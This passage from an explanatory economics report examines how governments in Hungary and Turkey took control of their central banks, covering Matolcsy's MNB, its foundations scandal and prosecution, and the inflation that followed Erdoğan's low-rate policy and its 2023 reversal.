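Simor's term ended on 3 March 2013, less than eight months after the Commission closed its case, and György Matolcsy, Orbán's economy minister, became governor the next day. The council had nine members at that month's rate meeting, the most the 2011 law allowed. Júlia Király, a deputy governor from Simor's time, resigned in April and called her resignation a "signal of the severity of the situation", according to Budapest Business Journal's *PM nominates Ferenc Gerhardt as MNB deputy governor*. Orbán replaced her with one of the outside members from 2011. By the end of April, he or his parliamentary majority had chosen everyone on the council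 without his dismissing anyone.

The MNB absorbed the supervisor that October. The ECB complained that parliament had again voted before hearing its opinion (Budapest Business Journal's *ECB cites concerns over MNB-PSzÁF merger*). Its earlier objection to demoting the governor no longer applied, because Matolcsy ran the merged institution. Britain moved bank supervision into the Bank of England the same year, so the merger alone is weak evidence of capture.

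### Rate cuts and cheap loans

The rate cuts began while Simor was still governor. In August 2012, with inflation near 6%, the four outside members outvoted him and his deputies and cut the policy rate from 7% to 6.75%. The council then cut it every month for almost two years. The rate was 5.25% when Simor left, 2.1% in July 2014 and 0.9% by May 2016.

In June 2013 the MNB also launched the Funding for Growth Scheme. The MNB lent to commercial banks at 0%, and they lent the money to small and medium-sized firms at no more than 2.5%, while the policy rate was above 4%. By 2017 banks had lent about 2.8 trillion forints through the scheme, roughly 8% of a year's GDP. The Bank of England had started a scheme of cheap funding for banks in 2012, so the tool was not unusual, although Hungary's was large. *Matolcsy már többször keményen összeveszett Orbánnal, aztán jött a végső nagy szakítás*, an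 article in the opposition newspaper Népszava, claims that the scheme poured free money into companies close to the government and helped to bring inflation back in the 2020s.

### Why inflation stayed low

Hungary's inflation fell almost to zero after Orbán's takeover of the National Bank, whereas in the inflation-bias model, inflation rises within a year or two of a government appointing a more compliant central banker. The table gives average annual inflation.

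| Year | Policy rate at year-end | Inflation in Hungary | Inflation in the euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.75% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 2.1% | −0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2016 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2019 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 2.4% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 2022 | 13% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| 2023 | 10.75% | 17.6% | 5.4% |

Much of the fall in inflation came from abroad. Hungary trades mostly with the euro area, where inflation was also close to zero, and oil prices collapsed in 2014. Poland and the Czech Republic also had inflation around zero in these years, and their central banks cut rates to record lows. Hungary's government lowered inflation further by ordering cuts in household gas, electricity and heating bills before the 2014 election.

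The cuts may also have been right. The real interest rate rose from about zero at the end of 2012 to above 2% at the end of 2014, because inflation fell faster than the policy rate. Unemployment was about 11% in 2012, and inflation from 2013 to 2016 was well below the MNB's 3% target. A central banker who cared only about that target would have cut too. The first cut, in August 2012, is harder to defend because inflation was then twice the target, but the cut was small, and the forecasters who expected inflation to fall were right.

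The government also faced constraints of its own. Hundreds of thousands of households had mortgages in Swiss francs or euros, so a collapse of the forint would have raised their repayments and angered voters. The IMF warned in its *2011 Article IV Report* (2012) that the danger of a falling currency left little room to cut rates. This restraint had nothing to do with the MNB's independence, and it weakened when the government converted most of these mortgages into forints from late 2014. EU law bars central banks from lending to governments, which probably stopped Hungary's government from borrowing from the MNB as Argentina's had from its own central bank. The EU is harder to credit for the low interest-rate risk in general, because the Commission had no say over the policy rate.

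Policy looks less neutral by 2019. The rate was still 0.9% that April, and Portfolio's *Hungary's central bank gets new Deputy Governor* (2019) reports that Mihály Patai, whom Orbán had recommended as deputy governor, told parliament that this rate would remain sustainable. Inflation averaged 3.4% that year. Under the Taylor rule with a 3% target, no output gap and a normal real interest rate of zero, rather than Taylor's original 2%, the policy rate would have been 3.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.6%. The MNB had an ordinary reason to stay below that, since the ECB's deposit rate was negative and a much higher rate in Hungary would have pushed up the forint. Still, it was taking more risk with inflation than it had in 2014.

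### The surge of 2022 and 2023

Hungarian inflation peaked at 25.7% in January 2023, the highest in the EU. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy and food costs across the region, and in 2022 Hungary's average inflation of 14.5% was close to the Polish and Czech figures. In 2023 Hungary's average was about six points higher than theirs, and that gap must have a cause specific to Hungary.

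Possible causes of Hungary's inflation include years of cheap lending, large payments to families and pensioners before the April 2022 election, a weak forint, and the end of government caps on energy and fuel prices. The caps had delayed some inflation from 2022 until 2023. A simple comparison of averages cannot separate these causes, and a captured central bank accounts for only some of them.

The MNB also did not respond like a bank that simply obeyed the government. It began raising rates in June 2021, before most of the EU, and had raised them to 13% by September 2022. When the forint fell to a record low that October, it offered banks 18% on overnight deposits. In December 2022 Matolcsy attacked the government's economic policy before a parliamentary committee, which Népszava describes as his final break with Orbán. By then he had been governor for almost ten years. His loyalty had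 lasted while low rates were easy to justify and ended when his interests and Orbán's conflicted.

### The foundations

In 2014 the MNB set up the Pallas Athéné foundations, officially to promote economic education, and endowed them with 266.4 billion forints, about $820 million at 2026 exchange rates. The money came from currency profits. If a central bank buys a euro for 270 forints and later sells it for 310, it makes a profit of 40 forints. The MNB could have kept these profits to cover future losses or paid them into the state budget, where parliament would have decided how to spend them.

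Népszava reports that the MNB's supervisory board warned the government and parliament from the start that the foundations were unlawful, and that no authority acted. In 2016 a Fidesz deputy, Erik Bánki, proposed a law to hide the foundations' spending. The Constitutional Court held that the money was still public, according to the continentalwire newsletter *Orbán Lost Power. Then Prosecutors Came for His Banker*.

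The State Audit Office published its findings in March 2025, days after Matolcsy's second term ended. Optima, the foundations' asset manager, was handling almost 500 billion forints, 407 billion of it public money (Vesti.bg's *Задържаха бившия шеф на Унгарската национална банка Дьорд Матолчи* (2026)). Some came from a university foundation in Kecskemét, which had lent Optima most of its state funding for a new campus. The auditors said poor oversight might have caused losses of up to 150 billion forints, according to Realtid's *Ungerns förre centralbankschef gripen*. They also found inadequate controls over the MNB's property investments, including a "wasteful" renovation of its headquarters, and reported suspected crimes to prosecutors (G4Media's *Poliţia ungară investighează o fundaţie educațională din subordinea Băncii Naţionale a Ungariei*).

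Prosecutors suspect that Matolcsy tried to keep control of the money after leaving the MNB. On 28 February 2025, his second-to-last working day, a private equity fund represented by Optima signed an agreement to lend securities. tportal's *Teške malverzacije u Mađarskoj* reports that prosecutors call the agreement a sham, meant to pass the assets to people he could still influence so that he and his son Ádám could invest them for their own profit. Both men deny wrongdoing. Matolcsy says the MNB had no legal power to interfere because the foundations acted independently.

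### After the 2026 election

Police opened their investigation in March 2025, while Orbán was still in power, so it did not begin as retaliation by his successor. It moved much faster after Péter Magyar defeated him in April 2026. In May the authorities seized about 92 billion forints in cash and securities in a money-laundering inquiry that covered 97 people and 36 companies, and parliament set up its own committee of inquiry. In September investigators questioned Matolcsy in a separate case about whether MNB supervisors had abused their powers in 2023 to pressure the Hungarian arm of Austria's Erste Bank, an allegation he also denies.

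Prosecutors detained György Matolcsy on 21 October on suspicion of fraud and using a forged document. On 23 November a Budapest court extended his detention until 23 February 2027 and refused bail. According to Infostart's *Meghosszabbították Matolcsy György letartóztatását* (2026), the court said evidence gathered since October had strengthened the suspicion. No court has yet tried the case.

If the prosecutors are right, the foundations mainly benefited Matolcsy's family and friends. Enriching them would be a different failure from setting interest rates to suit the government, but the takeover made it easier. Orbán's government had put a close ally in charge, its members of parliament tried to hide the spending, and the authorities ignored warnings for a decade.

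Mihály Varga, who succeeded Matolcsy as economy minister in 2013 and as governor in 2025, has given the parliamentary committee tens of thousands of pages of documents, according to Antena 3's *Fostul șef al Băncii Naționale a Ungariei*. Orbán also chose Varga, whose six-year term runs until March 2031. EU rules now give Varga the same protection from Magyar that Simor had from Orbán.

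## Turkey's dismissed governors and its low-rate experiment, 2019–2023

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors of the Central Bank of the Republic of Turkey (CBRT) between July 2019 and March 2021. Turkey is outside the European Union, so no treaty stopped him. The next governor cut the policy rate from 19% to 8.5%, and inflation rose above 85%. Erdoğan defended low rates by arguing that high interest rates cause inflation, a theory most economists reject.

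### Pressure before the dismissals

A 2001 law gave the CBRT instrument independence, and inflation fell from above 50% that year to below 10% in 2004. Erdoğan, prime minister from 2003 and president from 2014, later began publicly calling for lower rates. "This interest rate must fall," he said in September 2012.

Demiralp Yılankaya and Demiralp Cuda (2019), in *Erosion of Central Bank independence in Turkey*, found that such pressure grew over the decade before their study and that the CBRT gave in to it, although the law still protected its choice of instruments. They connect this to the rising cost of losing office, which gave the government more reason to control state institutions. The CBRT was significantly less likely to raise rates after a comment asking for lower ones, according to the summary of their results by Çakmaklı, Demiralp and Güneş (2021), in *How do exchange rates respond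 to political rhetoric by populist leaders?*

Çakmaklı and colleagues searched Bloomberg's archive from January 2010 to August 2020 for reports that mentioned a country's leader and interest rates. They marked each day on which the leader asked for lower rates, counting several comments on one day as one. They started with 66 countries, but only six had leaders who commented often enough to study, and Turkey had the most comments. On a day when Erdoğan asked for lower rates, the lira lost about 0.2% against the dollar.

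These correlations do not prove that the CBRT obeyed. As with Weise's correlation for the Fed, a slowing economy could explain both the political pressure and the bank's decisions. Demiralp (2024), in *Silence is golden*, compares the problem to advising someone with a headache to take a painkiller when they always take one anyway. But in similar tests, Donald Trump's comments had no significant effect on the Fed's decisions, so the Turkish result is probably more than a side effect of slow growth.

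Demiralp also observes that public criticism of the CBRT became much rarer after 2019, even as the bank's independence weakened further. The number of hostile comments or dismissed governors can fall because the bank is already doing what the government wants.

### The decrees of July 2018

Until 2018 the Council of Ministers appointed the central bank's governor for five years, and the governor recommended the deputies, according to the bank's *Governing Bodies*. In July 2018 Turkey moved from a parliamentary to a presidential system, and the government rewrote these rules by decree. BloombergQuint's *Turkey Strips Government of Role in Naming Central Bank Chief* reported that the first decree removed the five-year term and the governor's say in choosing deputies. A second, on 10 July, let the president appoint the governor, the deputies and the rest of the Monetary Policy Committee, which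 sets interest rates, to four-year terms. Deputies also no longer needed ten years' experience, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period*.

The changes also let the president dismiss governors. The main opposition party challenged this power, and in June 2024 the Constitutional Court published a ruling that annulled it and gave parliament 12 months to pass a law on the matter, Business Recorder reported. Parliament had authorised the government to adapt existing laws to the presidential system, and the Court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024) explains that many of the decree-law's provisions went beyond this. The justice minister replied that the president still had the constitutional power to appoint senior officials (Hürriyet Daily News, *Top court's ruling won't affect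 presidential powers, says minister*).

The ruling came almost six years after the decree and did not return any governor to office. In Argentina, by contrast, a judge had suspended Redrado's removal within a day.

### Four governors

The table gives the policy rate, which the CBRT charges commercial banks for one-week loans, and the latest annual inflation figure available when each governor took office and left.

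| Governor | In office | Policy rate, entry to exit | Inflation, entry to exit | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to 6 July 2019 | 7.5% to 24% | 7.5% to 15.7% | Stated: missed targets. Reported: would not cut rates |
| Murat Uysal | 6 July 2019 to 7 November 2020 | 24% to 10.25% | 15.7% to 11.9% | Stated: none. Reported: falling lira and lost reserves |
| Naci Ağbal | 7 November 2020 to 20 March 2021 | 10.25% to 19% | 11.9% to 15.6% | Stated: none. Reported: raised rates |
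| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 20 March 2021 to 9 June 2023 | 19% to 8.5% | 15.6% to 39.6% | Stated: none. Reported: change of policy after the 2023 election |

The stated reason for Çetinkaya's removal comes from an opposition spokesman quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP slams the removal of central bank chief*. It poorly explains the decision, because inflation had fallen since the previous October, when it was 25%, and Erdoğan later kept Kavcıoğlu for more than two years while inflation was much further from the official 5% target. Pierini (2019), in *A Central Bank as the Symbol of Turkey's Political Thriller*, attributed the dismissal to a long dispute between Erdoğan and successive governors over interest rates.

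According to Central Banking's *How Turkey's president created chaos in economic policy-making*, Erdoğan made it clear each time that he was dismissing the governor for not following his wishes on monetary policy. This fits the dismissals of Çetinkaya and Ağbal. Erdoğan removed Ağbal two days after a rate rise of two percentage points, and the dismissal set off a sharp fall in the lira.

It fits Uysal less well. Daily Sabah's *Turkey's central bank governor Çetinkaya removed from duty* (2019) reported that he promised on taking office to apply monetary policy "independently". He then cut the policy rate from 24% to 8.25% in ten months and raised it only once, in September 2020. By then the lira was near a record low and the CBRT had spent much of its foreign currency supporting it, so Erdoğan may have dismissed him for the results of a policy Erdoğan himself had wanted.

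### The case for low rates

Some of Erdoğan's defenders made a fairly ordinary argument. In *Erdoğan and the interest rates debate*, published in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, Ünay (2015) argued that hasty rate rises had made the economy lose momentum and that a considerable cut was necessary to revive growth and investment. Many economists would say the same about an economy in a slump.

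In August 2021 Erdoğan said that "high interest rates would bring us higher inflation". The most plausible argument for this is that firms borrow to buy materials and pay wages, so higher rates raise their costs and they charge more. Economists accept that this can happen, but they usually expect high rates to lower inflation overall, because they reduce spending and strengthen the currency. Erdoğan also argued that high rates enrich the rich at the expense of the poor.

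In late 2021 the government presented low interest rates as part of a "new economic model" led by exports. Cheap credit would help firms expand, and a weaker lira would make Turkish goods cheaper abroad and imports more expensive at home. Turkey would then earn more foreign currency than it spent, which would steady the lira and bring inflation down. But Turkish exporters buy many of their materials and most of their energy abroad, so a weaker lira raises their costs too. The deficit on the current account, which covers trade and income from abroad, instead grew from about $7 billion in 2021 to nearly $50 billion in 2022, although a jump in the cost of imported energy was enough to explain most of the increase.

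Erdoğan's advisers also found support in academic economics. The Fisher equation says that

i = r + πᵉ

where i is the interest rate, r is the real interest rate and πᵉ is expected inflation. In the long run, r depends on things such as economic growth that a central bank cannot control. If r is 2% and the central bank holds i at 7% forever, inflation has to settle at 5%. The neo-Fisherian argument is that a central bank can therefore lower inflation by permanently lowering its policy rate. If people see that inflation will be lower later, firms will raise prices by less now. One presidential adviser, Cemil Ertem, cited this literature in a 2018 newspaper column and said it was what Erdoğan had been arguing all along.

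Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2023), in *Exchange rate and inflation under weak monetary policy*, explain that a low interest rate could reduce inflation only if people take it as a sign that the central bank is now aiming for lower inflation. Otherwise, they will conclude that the bank has stopped responding to inflation. Erdoğan had removed governors for keeping rates high, which made the second conclusion much more natural. Gürkaynak and colleagues also think he misread the correlation between interest rates and inflation. The two do tend to be high at the same time, but largely because central banks raise rates when inflation rises.

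### The Taylor principle

The standard theory relies on the Taylor principle, which says that the policy rate must rise by more than inflation does if inflation is to be kept stable. Without its output term, and with a response to inflation that can vary, the Taylor rule becomes

i = r + π* + φ(π − π*)

where π* is the inflation target and φ is how strongly the central bank responds when inflation departs from it. The principle requires φ to be greater than 1. The table applies the rule with a normal real rate of 2% and Turkey's target of 5%. The real rate, in brackets, is the policy rate minus current inflation.

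| Response to inflation | Inflation at 5% | Inflation at 15% | Inflation at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1.5 | 7% (2%) | 22% (7%) | 37% (12%) |
| φ = 0.5 | 7% (2%) | 12% (−3%) | 17% (−8%) |
| φ = 0 | 7% (2%) | 7% (−8%) | 7% (−18%) |
| φ = −0.3 | 7% (2%) | 4% (−11%) | 1% (−24%) |

In the first row, higher inflation raises the real cost of borrowing, so people spend less and inflation slows. In the other rows, higher inflation lowers that cost. If people start to expect 15% inflation for any reason, they have a motive to borrow and buy now. Their spending then helps push prices up as they expected, and nothing in the rule brings inflation back to 5%.

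### Estimating the CBRT's response

Central banks respond to the economy, so the effects of their decisions are hard to isolate. Gürkaynak and colleagues treat Turkey as close to an experiment because they think its central bank's response to inflation changed for reasons unrelated to the economy. The reasons they give are that frequent elections and referendums made the government want fast growth, that Erdoğan had misread the correlation between interest rates and inflation, and that steep rate cuts had worked well in the 2009 recession.

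They also rule out one obvious economic motive, that the government needed low rates to afford its debt. Public debt fell from about 40% of GDP in 2010 to 28% in 2017, and insurance against a Turkish default was fairly cheap for most of those years. In Argentina, by contrast, the government did need the central bank's money.

The experiment is less clean around 2010 than later because the CBRT may have kept rates low partly in response to economic conditions. Foreign money was pouring into emerging markets, and the CBRT said it was keeping its policy rate low to discourage short-term inflows while restraining bank lending by other means. Gürkaynak and colleagues interpret these other means as attempts to limit the damage from rates that political pressure kept too low. Both explanations could be true.

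They estimated φ from monthly data for January 2002 to August 2021, allowing φ, the normal real rate and the response to output to change gradually. The CBRT often lent at several rates at once, partly to tighten policy without raising the official rate and angering the government. The estimates are therefore based on the average rate that banks paid.

In the early years, the estimates are consistent with a φ of at least 1. It falls below 1 in about 2010 and soon becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a second estimate that starts in 2011, φ is below 1 almost throughout. Gürkaynak and colleagues say that it eventually became negative, meaning that the CBRT cut rates as inflation rose. The evidence is stronger for a weak response than for a negative one, since the estimates stop just before the cuts of autumn 2021. But the response during those cuts was clearly negative. Between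 August and December 2021, inflation rose by about 17 percentage points and the policy rate fell by five, or about 0.3 points for each point that inflation rose.

The lira and inflation both worsened after the CBRT's response weakened. Gürkaynak and colleagues compared Turkey with ten other emerging economies that had floating currencies and inflation targets, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. From 2003 to September 2021, the price of a dollar rose by about 420% in lira and by about 30% on average in the other currencies, with most of the gap opening after 2011. Until then, Turkish inflation had been higher than inflation in the other countries but had roughly moved with it. Afterwards, it rose further above theirs.

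They also split inflation and the lira's depreciation into long-run trends and short-run noise. The two long-run trends moved together so closely that a single source of shocks could account for both. The researchers would expect this if weak monetary policy drove both trends, though it does not show which caused the other.

Their simulations show how this could happen. In one, lowering φ from 1.5 to 0.75 makes the same inflationary shock raise inflation much more. In another, the central bank follows a normal rule until it reaches a politically imposed ceiling on the policy rate. The second is closer to Turkey, since Erdoğan never objected to low rates when inflation was low. Both use textbook values rather than Turkish ones, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

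This account has difficulty explaining the timing. If φ was near zero from 2011, inflation had no anchor for a decade, yet it ended every year from 2011 to 2016 between 6% and 10.5%. The theory allows for this because many paths for inflation are possible when φ is below 1, including stable ones, but that also makes the theory hard to refute. It is much better at explaining why inflation could spiral than why it did so in 2021.

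Inflation fell from 15.7% in June 2019 to 11.8% in December, while Uysal cut the policy rate from 24% to 12%. Erdoğan's supporters could also cite this period, but inflation had started falling under Çetinkaya's 24% rate, and monetary policy takes many months to work. The lira had also recovered from its 2018 crash.

### The cuts of autumn 2021

Kavcıoğlu had been a member of parliament for Erdoğan's party and had written newspaper columns arguing that higher rates cause higher inflation. Investors expected him to cut rates at once, but he kept the policy rate at 19% for almost six months. In August Erdoğan publicly predicted lower rates and added, "I guess I am giving this signal to somewhere." The committee still did not cut rates that month and promised to keep the policy rate above inflation.

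It broke the promise in September, cutting the rate to 18% when the latest inflation figure was 19.25%. On 14 October Erdoğan dismissed three committee members: Abdullah Yavaş and the deputy governors Semih Tümen and Uğur Namık Küçük. Press reports said at least one of them had opposed the September cut. A week later the committee cut by two points, twice the size of the September cut, and further cuts brought the rate to 14% in December. The dismissals gave the remaining members a reason to agree, but Kavcıoğlu had begun cutting rates before they happened.

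By 20 December the price of a dollar in lira had more than doubled since the day before the first cut. Gürkaynak and colleagues show that the yield on five-year government bonds and the rate on consumer loans both rose as the CBRT cut its policy rate, although a government usually hopes such cuts will lower longer-term rates. Investors had concluded that the bank would not control inflation, so they demanded more interest to lend for years at a time. If they had believed the neo-Fisherian argument, these rates should have fallen.

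### The real interest rate in October 2022

The CBRT cut its policy rate again in August, September and October 2022 (Economy Middle East, *Turkish inflation reaches a 24-year high of 85.5%*), bringing it to 10.5%. Consumer prices in October were 85.51% higher than a year earlier, according to the official figures in Daily Sabah (2022).

At low inflation, subtracting inflation from the interest rate gives a good estimate of the real rate. Here it gives −75%, which is misleading. Someone who lends 100 lira at 10.5% gets back 110.5 lira after a year. If goods that cost 100 lira now cost 185.51, that money buys

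110.5 ÷ 185.51 = 0.596

or about 60% of what the original 100 lira would have bought. The real rate was therefore about −40%.

This calculation uses past inflation, but borrowers and lenders care about the year ahead. Forecasters surveyed by the CBRT expected prices to rise by about 37% over the next 12 months, which gives a real rate of about −20%. Prices actually rose by 61%, which gives −32%. On any of these measures, anyone able to borrow near the policy rate could buy almost anything that held its value and repay the loan in lira worth much less.

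The official figures may also have been too low. Al-Monitor's *Turkish inflation hits 85.5% as doubts linger over official data* (2022) reported that alternative surveys showed much higher inflation and that people suspected the government of pressuring the statistics agency. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey releases official May inflation a touch below 40%* reported that ENAG, a group of economists in Istanbul, estimated inflation at 109% for May 2023, when the official figure was about 40%. ENAG's estimates are harder to judge than the online price index for Argentina, which its author had checked against official figures in four other countries.

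### The exchange-rate-protected deposits

On 20 December 2021, with the lira falling fast, the government announced a new kind of bank deposit, which worked as follows:

1. A saver puts lira in a bank for a fixed period, such as three months, at an interest rate close to the policy rate.
2. At the end of the period, the bank pays the interest.
3. If the dollar has risen against the lira by more than the interest, the state pays the saver the difference.

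Suppose a saver deposits 100,000 lira for three months at 14% a year, which earns 3,500 lira. If the dollar rises 20%, from 12 to 14.4 lira, the saver receives 20,000 lira on top of the deposit, of which the bank pays 3,500 and the state 16,500. If the dollar rises 2%, the saver keeps the 3,500 lira and the state pays nothing. The saver therefore earns whichever is higher, the lira interest or the dollar's gain, and pays nothing for the guarantee.

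The scheme gave people a reason to hold lira without a rise in the policy rate. It stopped the panic, together with large sales of the CBRT's foreign currency and pressure on big depositors. A dollar still cost about 60% more lira at the end of the year than at the start of September. The scheme also undermined the government's own theory, because savers would not hold lira at the official interest rate and the state had to use the scheme to offer them a higher return.

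The Treasury covered deposits that savers made in lira, and the CBRT covered those they had converted from foreign currency. The Treasury paid out about 92.5 billion lira in 2022. The CBRT reported a loss of 818 billion lira for 2023, or about $28 billion at the year-end exchange rate, and these deposits caused much of it. Taxpayers bore the Treasury's share. The CBRT could create the lira it owed, but this added to inflation unless it withdrew the money later, so everyone who held unprotected lira shared that risk. The guarantee benefited people with large savings most, partly at the expense of people with none. It was also risky because payouts were largest when the lira fell furthest, which was when creating more lira would do the most harm.

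### Policy, the pandemic and energy prices

Turkish inflation first surged between August and December 2021, rising from about 19% to 36% as the central bank cut interest rates and the lira collapsed. The pandemic does not explain this surge, because it disrupted supplies everywhere, yet inflation in the United States and the euro area rose by about two percentage points over the same months. Russia's invasion of Ukraine does not explain it either, because the invasion did not begin to raise energy prices until February 2022.

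The energy shock matters much more in 2022. In October producer prices for electricity and gas were 554.56% higher than a year earlier, or about 6.5 times their old level, according to the Turkish Ministry of Treasury and Finance (2022). The dollar had roughly doubled against the lira over the same year, which alone would have roughly doubled energy prices in lira. A different Turkish interest rate could not have prevented the rest of the increase, a factor of more than three, which must have come mostly from world prices and the government's decisions on tariffs.

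Other countries faced the same world prices, however, and even Hungary's inflation, the highest in the EU, peaked at less than a third of Turkey's. Turkish policy was almost certainly the main cause of this gap, because it is so large and so much of it opened before the war. The gap is not an exact measure of the policy's effect, since the two economies differ and a weak currency magnifies any rise in import prices.

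Inflation then fell to 39.6% in May 2023, even though the CBRT had cut the policy rate to 8.5%. The fall does little to support Erdoğan's case, because annual inflation compares prices with those of a year before, and it was bound to fall once the jumps of about 14% in December 2021 and 11% in January 2022 dropped out of the comparison. The government also gave households free gas before the May election, which helped pull inflation below 40% while other prices kept rising, as Daily Sabah (2023) reported. Erdoğan won the election and in June replaced Kavcıoğlu with a governor who raised rates.

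## Turkey's return to conventional policy since 2023

In June 2023, Erdoğan appointed his fourth central bank governor since 2019. Convincing people that this governor could keep interest rates high was harder than making the appointment, because Erdoğan was still president and could dismiss this one too. Inflation has since fallen from a peak of 75% to about 30%, still far above the official 5% target.

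### Why Erdoğan changed course

Turkey was running out of dollars. According to *Services Inflation and the Exchange Rate in Türkiye* (Iyer, Roitman and Walsh, 2026), the CBRT had intervened in the currency market from mid-2022 to hold the exchange rate at about 18 to 20 lira to the dollar. By the start of June 2023 its net reserves, which deduct its short-term debts in foreign currency, were about −$6 billion. The country was also spending nearly $60 billion a year more abroad than it earned there, and had to borrow the difference. Just before the election run-off on 28 May, insuring Turkish government debt against default cost about 7% of the sum insured per year.

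The low-rate policy could last only as long as the CBRT had dollars to sell. The election also mattered because Erdoğan, having just won five more years, could accept a slowdown early in his term. Nordhaus's theory predicts tightening just after an election, so the reversal does not show that Erdoğan had changed his mind. In mid-June he told reporters that he had accepted the steps his new finance minister would take with the central bank, but that his own view of interest rates had not changed.

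That minister was Mehmet Şimşek, a former Merrill Lynch economist who had previously run the finance ministry and promised a return to "rational" policy. The new governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, had been an executive at American banks. In July Erdoğan appointed three new deputy governors, including Fatih Karahan, a former economist at the New York Fed. But Erdoğan did not disown the old policy, and he made Kavcıoğlu head of the banking regulator.

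Erkan resigned in February 2024 after press allegations about her family's influence at the bank, which she denied. Karahan took over and kept raising rates. Each of the previous three changes of governor had reversed the direction of policy. This was therefore the first sign that the new policy did not depend on one person at the CBRT, although it still depended on Erdoğan.

### Interest rates and inflation since June 2023

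The table shows the main decisions, with the latest annual inflation figure the committee had at the time.

| Decision | Policy rate | Inflation | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | 15% | 39.6% | First rise, from 8.5% |
| 21 March 2024 | 50% | 67.1% | Peak |
| 26 December 2024 | 47.5% | 47.1% | First cut |
| 6 March 2025 | 42.5% | 39.1% | Last cut before the political shock |
| 17 April 2025 | 46% | 38.1% | Rise after the shock |
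| 11 December 2025 | 38% | 31.1% | Fourth cut since July |
| 22 January 2026 | 37% | 30.9% | |
| 22 October 2026 | 36% | 29.7% | |

Between June 2023 and March 2024, the CBRT raised its policy rate by 41.5 percentage points while inflation rose by 27.5 points, or about 1.5 points for each point of inflation. This satisfied the Taylor principle, which the rate cuts of late 2021 had violated. Policy was still loose at first because the policy rate started far below inflation. The IMF's *Republic of Türkiye 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that the CBRT's lending to commercial banks had an average real cost of −35.4% in 2023 and −9.5% in 2024.

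Inflation kept rising for almost a year after the first interest rate increase. The CBRT stopped defending the lira, and the price of a dollar rose from about 20 lira to 26 within a month. The government also raised taxes on fuel and most purchases, and increased the minimum wage by 34%. Annual inflation peaked at 75.45% in May 2024 and fell to 61.78% by July, as Daily Sabah reported.

The CBRT raised its policy rate by five points to 50% ten days before nationwide local elections, in which Erdoğan's party finished second for the first time. Erdoğan allowed the increase, whereas Nixon had wanted easier money before a vote. Erdoğan also kept Karahan and Şimşek after the defeat. This is the best evidence that the CBRT had real freedom to act, though it would be stronger if the presidency had been at stake.

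A political decision then interrupted the cuts. On 19 March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival. Investors and savers rushed to sell lira. The CBRT's foreign-currency reserves, excluding gold, fell from $100.7 billion in mid-February to $70 billion at the end of May, according to Sözcü's *Merkez Bankası rezervleri 142 milyar dolar oldu*. The bank raised its overnight lending rate the day after the detention and its policy rate a month later. The IMF credits this response with quickly calming the markets. The episode shows the limits of letting a central bank set interest rates freely, since borrowers faced higher rates because of a shock that monetary policy did not cause.

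The CBRT began cutting interest rates again in July 2025, and the IMF thought it was moving too fast. The IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2025) warned that policy might not be tight enough to reduce inflation further. In early 2026, IMF staff recommended returning the policy rate to its end-2024 level and waiting for monthly inflation to match the target before cutting. They estimated that decisively tightening monetary and budget policy together would bring inflation below 10% in 2027 but reduce growth somewhat.

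War in Iran disrupted energy supplies from the end of February 2026, and the CBRT held its rate at 37% for five meetings. It cut the rate to 36% in October, after inflation came in below 30% for the first time since November 2021, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's Central Bank cuts policy rate by 100bps to 36 percent* (2026). Inflation was back at 30.08% in November, the statistics agency reported on 3 December. Citi and the Dutch bank ING both expected no cut at the committee's meeting later that month, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's inflation edges back above 30%, but underlying trend eases*.

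### Ending the protected deposits

The state had promised to compensate savers with protected deposits if the lira fell. In August 2023 these accounts held about 3.4 trillion lira (some $125 billion), roughly a quarter of all bank deposits. If the government had closed them all at once, savers could have moved that money into dollars and caused the currency collapse that the scheme was meant to prevent.

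The CBRT instead made ordinary lira deposits more attractive. It set commercial banks targets for moving customers out of the scheme, penalised banks that missed them, and raised its own rates, which pushed up interest on ordinary accounts. The dollar rose 20% over 2024, from about 29.5 lira to about 35.4, so a saver who earned 50% on an ordinary lira deposit gained 25% in dollars before tax (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). The guarantee was worth little to savers who expected the lira to keep falling that slowly.

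In early 2025 the CBRT closed the scheme to companies, and on 23 August 2025 it stopped opening or renewing accounts for nearly everyone else. By then only about 440 billion lira remained. The bank had removed its riskiest liability without a run on the lira, but savers and foreign investors earned very high returns for holding lira. Exporters also suffered, because Turkish prices rose by 44% in 2024 while the dollar rose by 20% against the lira, which raised Turkish costs in dollars by about a fifth.

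### Missed targets and three sets of expectations

The CBRT has missed its aim for inflation every year since the reversal.

| Year | Aim at the start of the year | Inflation at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | 44.4% |
| 2025 | 21%, raised to 24% in February | 30.9% |
| 2026 | 16% | 30.1% in November |

In August 2026 Karahan called this a "partial failure", according to Milliyet's *Merkez Bankası'nın yıl sonu enflasyon tahmini belli oldu!* (2026). Sabah's *Enflasyon tahmini yine değişti* reported that in November the bank raised its inflation target for the end of 2027 from 15% to 21%, and for the end of 2028 from 9% to 13.5%. The old targets were no longer believable, but each revision gives people a reason to doubt the next target.

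Forecasters have predicted inflation fairly accurately, unlike firms and households. In the CBRT's surveys of December 2024, forecasters expected inflation of about 27% over the next 12 months, firms about 48% and households about 63%. Actual inflation was 30.9%. The policy rate at the time of the surveys was 47.5%, so the real interest rate was well above zero based on forecasters' expectations, about zero based on firms' and negative based on households'.

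| | Expected inflation | Real value of a 47.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 27% | 16% |
| Firms | 48% | 0% |
| Households | 63% | −10% |

Borrowers paid more than the policy rate, so their real costs were higher than this, but the gap between the groups was just as wide. Monetary policy was extremely tight for a bond investor, while a family that expected prices to rise by 63% had good reason to buy a refrigerator immediately, even on credit. The IMF lists high household inflation expectations among the reasons consumer spending stayed strong.

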